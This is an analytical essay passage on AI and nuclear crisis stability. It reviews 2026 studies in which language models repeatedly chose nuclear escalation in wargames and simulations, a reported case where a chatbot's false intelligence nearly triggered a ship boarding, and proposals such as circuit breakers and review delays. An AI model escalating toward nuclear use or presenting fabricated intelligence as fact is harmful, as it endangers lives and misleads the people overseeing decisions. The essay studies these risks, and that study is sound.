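Scharre doubts that an automated system would have been as sceptical as Petrov was in 1983, but his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that a modern language model might. Three studies from 2026 give some idea of how such models behave in a nuclear crisis, although none tests how they respond to a false alarm.

Payne, who teaches at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, a chosen action was sometimes replaced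 with a more extreme one, and the opponent wasn't told it was accidental.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model made a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose an already extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. The accidents best fit Scharre's argument because the opponent saw an escalation and could not know it was unintended.

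GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a fixed last turn. The pressure of a deadline resembles the pressure to use missiles before losing them, but the result doesn't show what happens when a decision-maker has less time to think, because the deadline was set in turns, not minutes. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two. The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the stronger action on a turn gained territory.

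A much larger test found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, about half of them on escalation. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, but none chose to use them in more than 2 per cent.

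Part of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent is arithmetic. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ = 0.47

That gets halfway to Payne's figure. The rest presumably comes from the rules and from the way the two players provoked each other.

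Framing can change the result even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) reduced the problem to one move against an opponent who had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. The prompt presented it as a game, didn't mention civilians or ethics, and made launching a guaranteed win. When the model's side was already winning and didn't need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. GPT-5.2 launched nearly every time in every language.

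GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Study | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2 per cent of answers |
| Payne | A game of up to 40 turns between nuclear powers | Tactical use in 64 per cent of its games |
| Touchent | One move against a defenceless opponent | 93 to 100 per cent of runs |

The results differ so much that it makes little sense to ask how willing the model is to use nuclear weapons in general. The studies also don't show that models are more dangerous than people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. None of the three studies set a time limit for the models' turns, so they don't test whether fast interactions get out of control.

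Jensen and colleagues ran the same escalation prompts five times each and found that all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser could discover this inconsistency by asking several times, but would then need time to decide what to do with the conflicting answers. An adviser in a hurry would probably ask once and not learn that a second answer might differ.

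### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false and that an AI chatbot had helped to produce it (Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

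*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest retelling. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like ordinary analysis. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's error, and called off the operation.

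CNN relied on four anonymous sources. One said the report "almost started a war", but whether boarding the ship would have led to war is a guess. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had not commented when The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) appeared.

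In this case, people trusted a wrong output. People prepared the operation themselves, and no machine on the Chinese side reacted to an American one. The closest precedent is from Iraq in March 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. According to CNAS, the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft also failed, as it often had in exercises. The battery was in a mode that required a person to approve every shot, but the operator accepted the machine's identification, and the shot killed the Tornado's crew.

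Both cases had a human in the loop, but only the officials dealing with the ship rechecked the evidence in time, and even they did so after aircraft had taken off. CNN found that the military had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. It probably helped that the target was a cargo ship, because nobody could have checked a manifest with a missile 15 minutes away.

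## Proposals to slow AI-driven decisions, and where the comparison fails

The closest AI equivalent of a de-alerting proposal is in *The Age of AI*, a 2021 book by the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, quotes their call for the major powers to create "robust and accepted methods of maximizing decision time" in a crisis. They wanted rivals to agree on a mechanism that would give people time to think before making irrevocable decisions. They accepted that militaries would have to automate their defences, so the slowing would apply mainly to actions that can't be undone. The passage doesn't specify how long the delay should be or how one country would check on another, and most of the nuclear debate is about those details.

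The three men don't call this de-alerting. Five searches of the web, news and research papers in December 2026 found no source that applies the term "de-alerting" to AI, in military or other automated decisions. A longer search might find one.

Other writers also want to slow AI-driven decisions but don't use the term "de-alerting". Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, calls for "deliberate friction". He wants governments to monitor how fast AI systems respond and to limit how quickly models can update themselves without human oversight. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, comes closer to the idea of alert levels. It suggests crisis procedures in which a warning could trigger internal alerts and reversible preparations without also triggering visible military moves.

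### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts an automated process when it crosses a set limit. The New York Stock Exchange first introduced them after the crash of October 1987. Today, if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes. They stop it again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent they close for the day. The Dow fell about 9 per cent in the flash crash of 2010, but the first threshold at the time was 10 per cent, so the breakers didn't trip. Regulators then added breakers for individual shares.

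The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a military version of the circuit breaker. Governments would first agree on an "escalation metric" based on measures such as the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would then require every autonomous weapon and AI decision-support system to contain a breaker tied to that metric. If the fighting escalated too fast, the breakers would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could use the pause to find out what was happening.

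A financial exchange records the price of every trade, but an army can count only its own shots and has to guess at the enemy's, often while the enemy is jamming its sensors. The two sides' circuit breakers could therefore trip at different times, so that one army stopped while the other kept firing.

The metric could also favour whoever attacks first. If the breakers trip at 100 strikes in an hour, counting both sides, an attacker can make 99 strikes and stop, and the defender's first reply will trip them. Giving each side its own limit of 50 would be fairer, but the attacker could still strike first and use its 50 on the defender's launchers. The three authors recognise this risk. They want a metric that also catches subtler aggression, and rules that let a defender respond in proportion. They also accept that defenders may lose some ground to keep a skirmish from becoming a war. That is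 a lot to ask in the cases they describe, Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap between Poland and Lithuania and Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan, because a pause could give the attacker time to dig in.

### Five seconds to review

A simpler proposal is to require a minimum review time between a machine's recommendation and the action. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik wants Congress to set it at five seconds for lethal force. She takes the lower bound from studies of drivers retaking control of an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't work out what is happening around them, and extra time keeps helping until about seven. The upper bound comes from combat research, where delays of roughly ten seconds in updating positions made it much harder to tell friend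 from foe. Commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, some of which have only milliseconds to work.

Five seconds is enough to notice something odd but rarely enough to check it. Viteznik describes a naval officer who would need to know whether a radio signal really came from the ship in a satellite image, and nobody could establish that in five seconds. The rule would also permit a great deal of rubber-stamping. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation uses that word for an operator who has to approve a thousand targets in a day. Under a five-second rule, the required reviews would take:

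1,000 × 5 seconds = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes

The operator could comply with the five-second requirement and still finish approving the targets in a morning. A limit on how many targets one person may approve in a day would probably do more than the five-second requirement alone.

The exemption for incoming munitions also has a gap. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had classified the jet as a missile, so a rule that exempts missiles might well have exempted that shot. Viteznik says the operator had less than ten seconds, and she doesn't claim her rule would have saved the crew.

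### Hotlines and fail-safe reviews

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) suggest dedicated hotlines for military AI, modelled on the Moscow–Washington link of 1963 and a later one for cyber incidents. Their report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, suggests that India and Pakistan could particularly benefit. A hotline lets a leader ask the other side whether an attack was intended, but it doesn't slow decisions, so it is useful only if there is time to wait for an answer.

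An attack can leave too little time to use a hotline. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition, and one hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. No official could have reached an Indian counterpart in that time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that shorter decision times may undermine hotlines in general. A call can still help before a crisis, or after the first strike, when both sides are deciding what to do next.

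Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" for the same purpose in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). It is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet ships followed notification procedures to avoid misunderstandings. Countries would tell each other about autonomous systems they had deployed and share information after accidents. Horowitz expects this to work best in peacetime and points out that it is hard to convince an adversary that a software accident was an accident.

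Fail-safe reviews are meant to find faults before a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes them as regular, independent examinations of how a country's nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of its weapons. To cover AI, reviewers would have to trace where it enters the process, which may be far from the launch order, in intelligence analysis or in the software that sorts warnings. They would also have to question old assumptions, such as that a system behaves as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately.

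A review gains time indirectly, by removing causes of false alarms. A reviewer who examined NORAD's computers before November 1979 might have asked why an operational machine could run a training tape. AI may help with this work. Agahi suggests using it to spot unusual readings from failing sensors, and a similar check might have caught the faulty chip of 1980. A government can also start a review on its own, as the United States did in 2022. But companies now update AI models every few months, so a review could be out of date soon after it ends.

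### Why a human in the loop doesn't add time

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* would not call this an agreement but thought it showed a shared intent. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 similarly makes it American policy that AI must not compromise the requirement that people act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

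Both governments probably gave up little by making these pledges. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, militaries turn to AI to save money, time or staff, and they face little pressure to save these in nuclear war-fighting. The pledges still have some value, because they rule out a launch with no human decision behind it. But they don't set a minimum time for that decision, so a system that gives the president only ten seconds would still comply.

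They also leave AI free to shape what the president sees. Chris McGuire, another speaker in the ChinaTalk discussion, says that people often misquote the American position as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications). He thinks AI belongs throughout that system and that the restriction should cover only the decision to use the weapons. Su and colleagues worry that operators will come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgment. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may choose from options that an algorithm has written.

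Horowitz describes an older experiment that shows how a person can make a machine's errors worse. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a monitoring task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants did worse than those without the aid. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

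In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) notes that people who want a human in the loop presumably imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov. Petrov had minutes to think and his own reason to doubt the computer. A person who has neither can only approve the machine's recommendation or refuse it blindly.

### How quickly someone could remove the delay

Crews need between half a day and two days to restore several hundred missiles with safety switches pinned open. A software delay, by contrast, may be a single setting that an administrator could change in seconds, perhaps on every connected system at once, and satellites would not detect the change. It resembles the 1994 detargeting agreement in that either side could also reverse that agreement almost immediately.

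A re-alerting race would be different with delays on AI systems, because neither side gains much of a head start if both can restore full speed within seconds. But such a delay protects against very little, because a commander who suspects that the other side has removed its delay can do the same before anyone has time to object.

Engineers could make a delay harder to remove by building it into hardware. The precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Horowitz would like a modern equivalent for AI, which governments could share because it improves safety without improving the weapon, but he says it is unclear how one would work. Marwala points out that when AI is inside a missile or a submarine, nobody can correct its errors during the mission. Nobody could correct a badly designed delay built into the hardware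 either.

An army could also store its drones without their warheads. This would physically delay an attack, but the software would still run as fast as before.

### Inspecting warheads and inspecting code

An inspector can look inside a missile's nose cone and see that it is empty, but two drones may look identical even though only one needs human permission to fire. Horowitz says that a system's level of autonomy is "not directly observable", and War on the Rocks finds no simple way to verify pledges of human control. A government that let inspectors read its code would show a rival where to look for weaknesses, and it could still install a different version after they left.

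Slowing AI-driven decisions would be harder to verify than nuclear de-alerting, because nuclear inspectors at least had objects to count. The difference is one of degree, though, since Bailey and Barish doubted that inspectors could verify Minuteman safety switches or submarines at sea.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against all AI arms control, partly because AI's uses are hard to inspect. They write that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". According to a footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would hold the United States to it. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty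 of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear treaties. They would rather have the United States deny its rivals advanced chips and the tools to make them, and move as fast as it can.

Earlier work by Horowitz and by Su and colleagues doesn't reply to them directly, but it suggests some answers. One is that a treaty can regulate behaviour instead of capability. Su and colleagues cite the 1972 naval agreement and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, which set rules for how forces act near each other. A captain can see whether another ship is sailing dangerously without knowing what software it runs. Rules like these don't help much with a required delay, though, because outsiders can't see how long a person took to decide.

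Some delays are worth having even if the other side cheats. George H.W. Bush took bombers off alert in 1991 without waiting for a treaty, and a pause that stops a president from acting on a false alarm protects the United States whatever China does. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that any pause gives a faster enemy an advantage. They might be right about a cyber exchange, but a president with submarines at sea loses little by waiting.

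Their alternative also has an enforcement problem. They report that Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and that at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. They conclude that the United States should enforce its controls more strictly, but a supporter of arms control could likewise argue for stricter inspections.

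### Who can afford to wait

In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), Horowitz said that a country with a secure second-strike capability "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed", because it can always retaliate. In his 2026 article, he argues more broadly that automation offers speed and endurance but with some loss of reliability. A country that is sure its forces would survive an attack gains little from the extra speed, so it has less reason to accept that risk than a country that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to automate than the United States.

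Horowitz calls this an empirical question and says it is too early for evidence. Russia is an awkward case because it has missile submarines and mobile launchers, yet Vladimir Putin has promoted Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz's explanation is that Russia sees itself as weaker in conventional forces and so depends more on its nuclear ones. That is plausible, but it means that confidence in a second strike can't be the only factor.

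Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had proposed that the United States consider an AI-based command system, objected in 2019 that a second strike comes only after somebody has suffered a first one. They are right that waiting has terrible consequences if the attack is real, but it prevents a war if the alarm is false.

The confidence Horowitz relies on could shrink if AI makes hidden missiles easier to find. Su and colleagues warn that a worried country may then add more missiles or adopt launch on warning. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory argued that the United States should build road-mobile missiles, partly because AI may help others find its submarines. Chinese experts have similar worries about their own mobile launchers. However, Su and colleagues note that nobody has yet directly linked AI to the steps some countries are taking towards launch on warning.

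Horowitz doubts that submarines will become easy to track soon. Tracking them would take huge numbers of sensors and better batteries, and underwater communication is slow. A truck-mounted missile can also be moved while the attacker's weapon is in flight. But leaders who fear such tracking may move to launch on warning years before it works, if it ever does. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write that a frightened government might automate more of its launch process, put its weapons on higher alert or give field commanders more authority to fire.

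Submarines don't help a crew that has to shoot down a missile. Suppose a ship's radar first sees one 30 kilometres away, flying at a kilometre a second, and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it:

30 − 20 = 10 seconds to decide

If a ship's crew has ten seconds to stop an incoming missile, a five-second review uses half of that time, and a 15-second review means the missile hits the ship. Someone defending a computer network may have even less time. This is why Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wanted defences to be automated but irreversible decisions to be made slowly. The distinction is clear if the ship's system only shoots at the incoming missile, but not if it also fires at the aircraft or base that launched it.

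### No exchange to stop the fighting

A stock exchange can impose a pause because every trade passes through its computers. The pause stops everyone at once, so no trader has to trust another to comply. *Preventing a flash war* concedes that combat has no such central authority and proposes a treaty to take its place. It cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as proof that governments can cooperate like this. But that organisation's inspectors have months to examine stockpiles and factories. A military circuit breaker would have to work within seconds, during a war, even when one side was winning and had a strong reason to disable it.

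An army could still set limits for itself, as trading firms do for their programs. It might require its offensive systems to stop after a fixed number of strikes until a commander authorized more. This would need no regulator and no trust between the two sides. It would halt only one side of a flash war, though that might be enough if the other side's systems were mostly reacting to its attacks. An enemy that learned the number could plan around it, so the army would probably keep it secret, but then the limit couldn't reassure anyone else.
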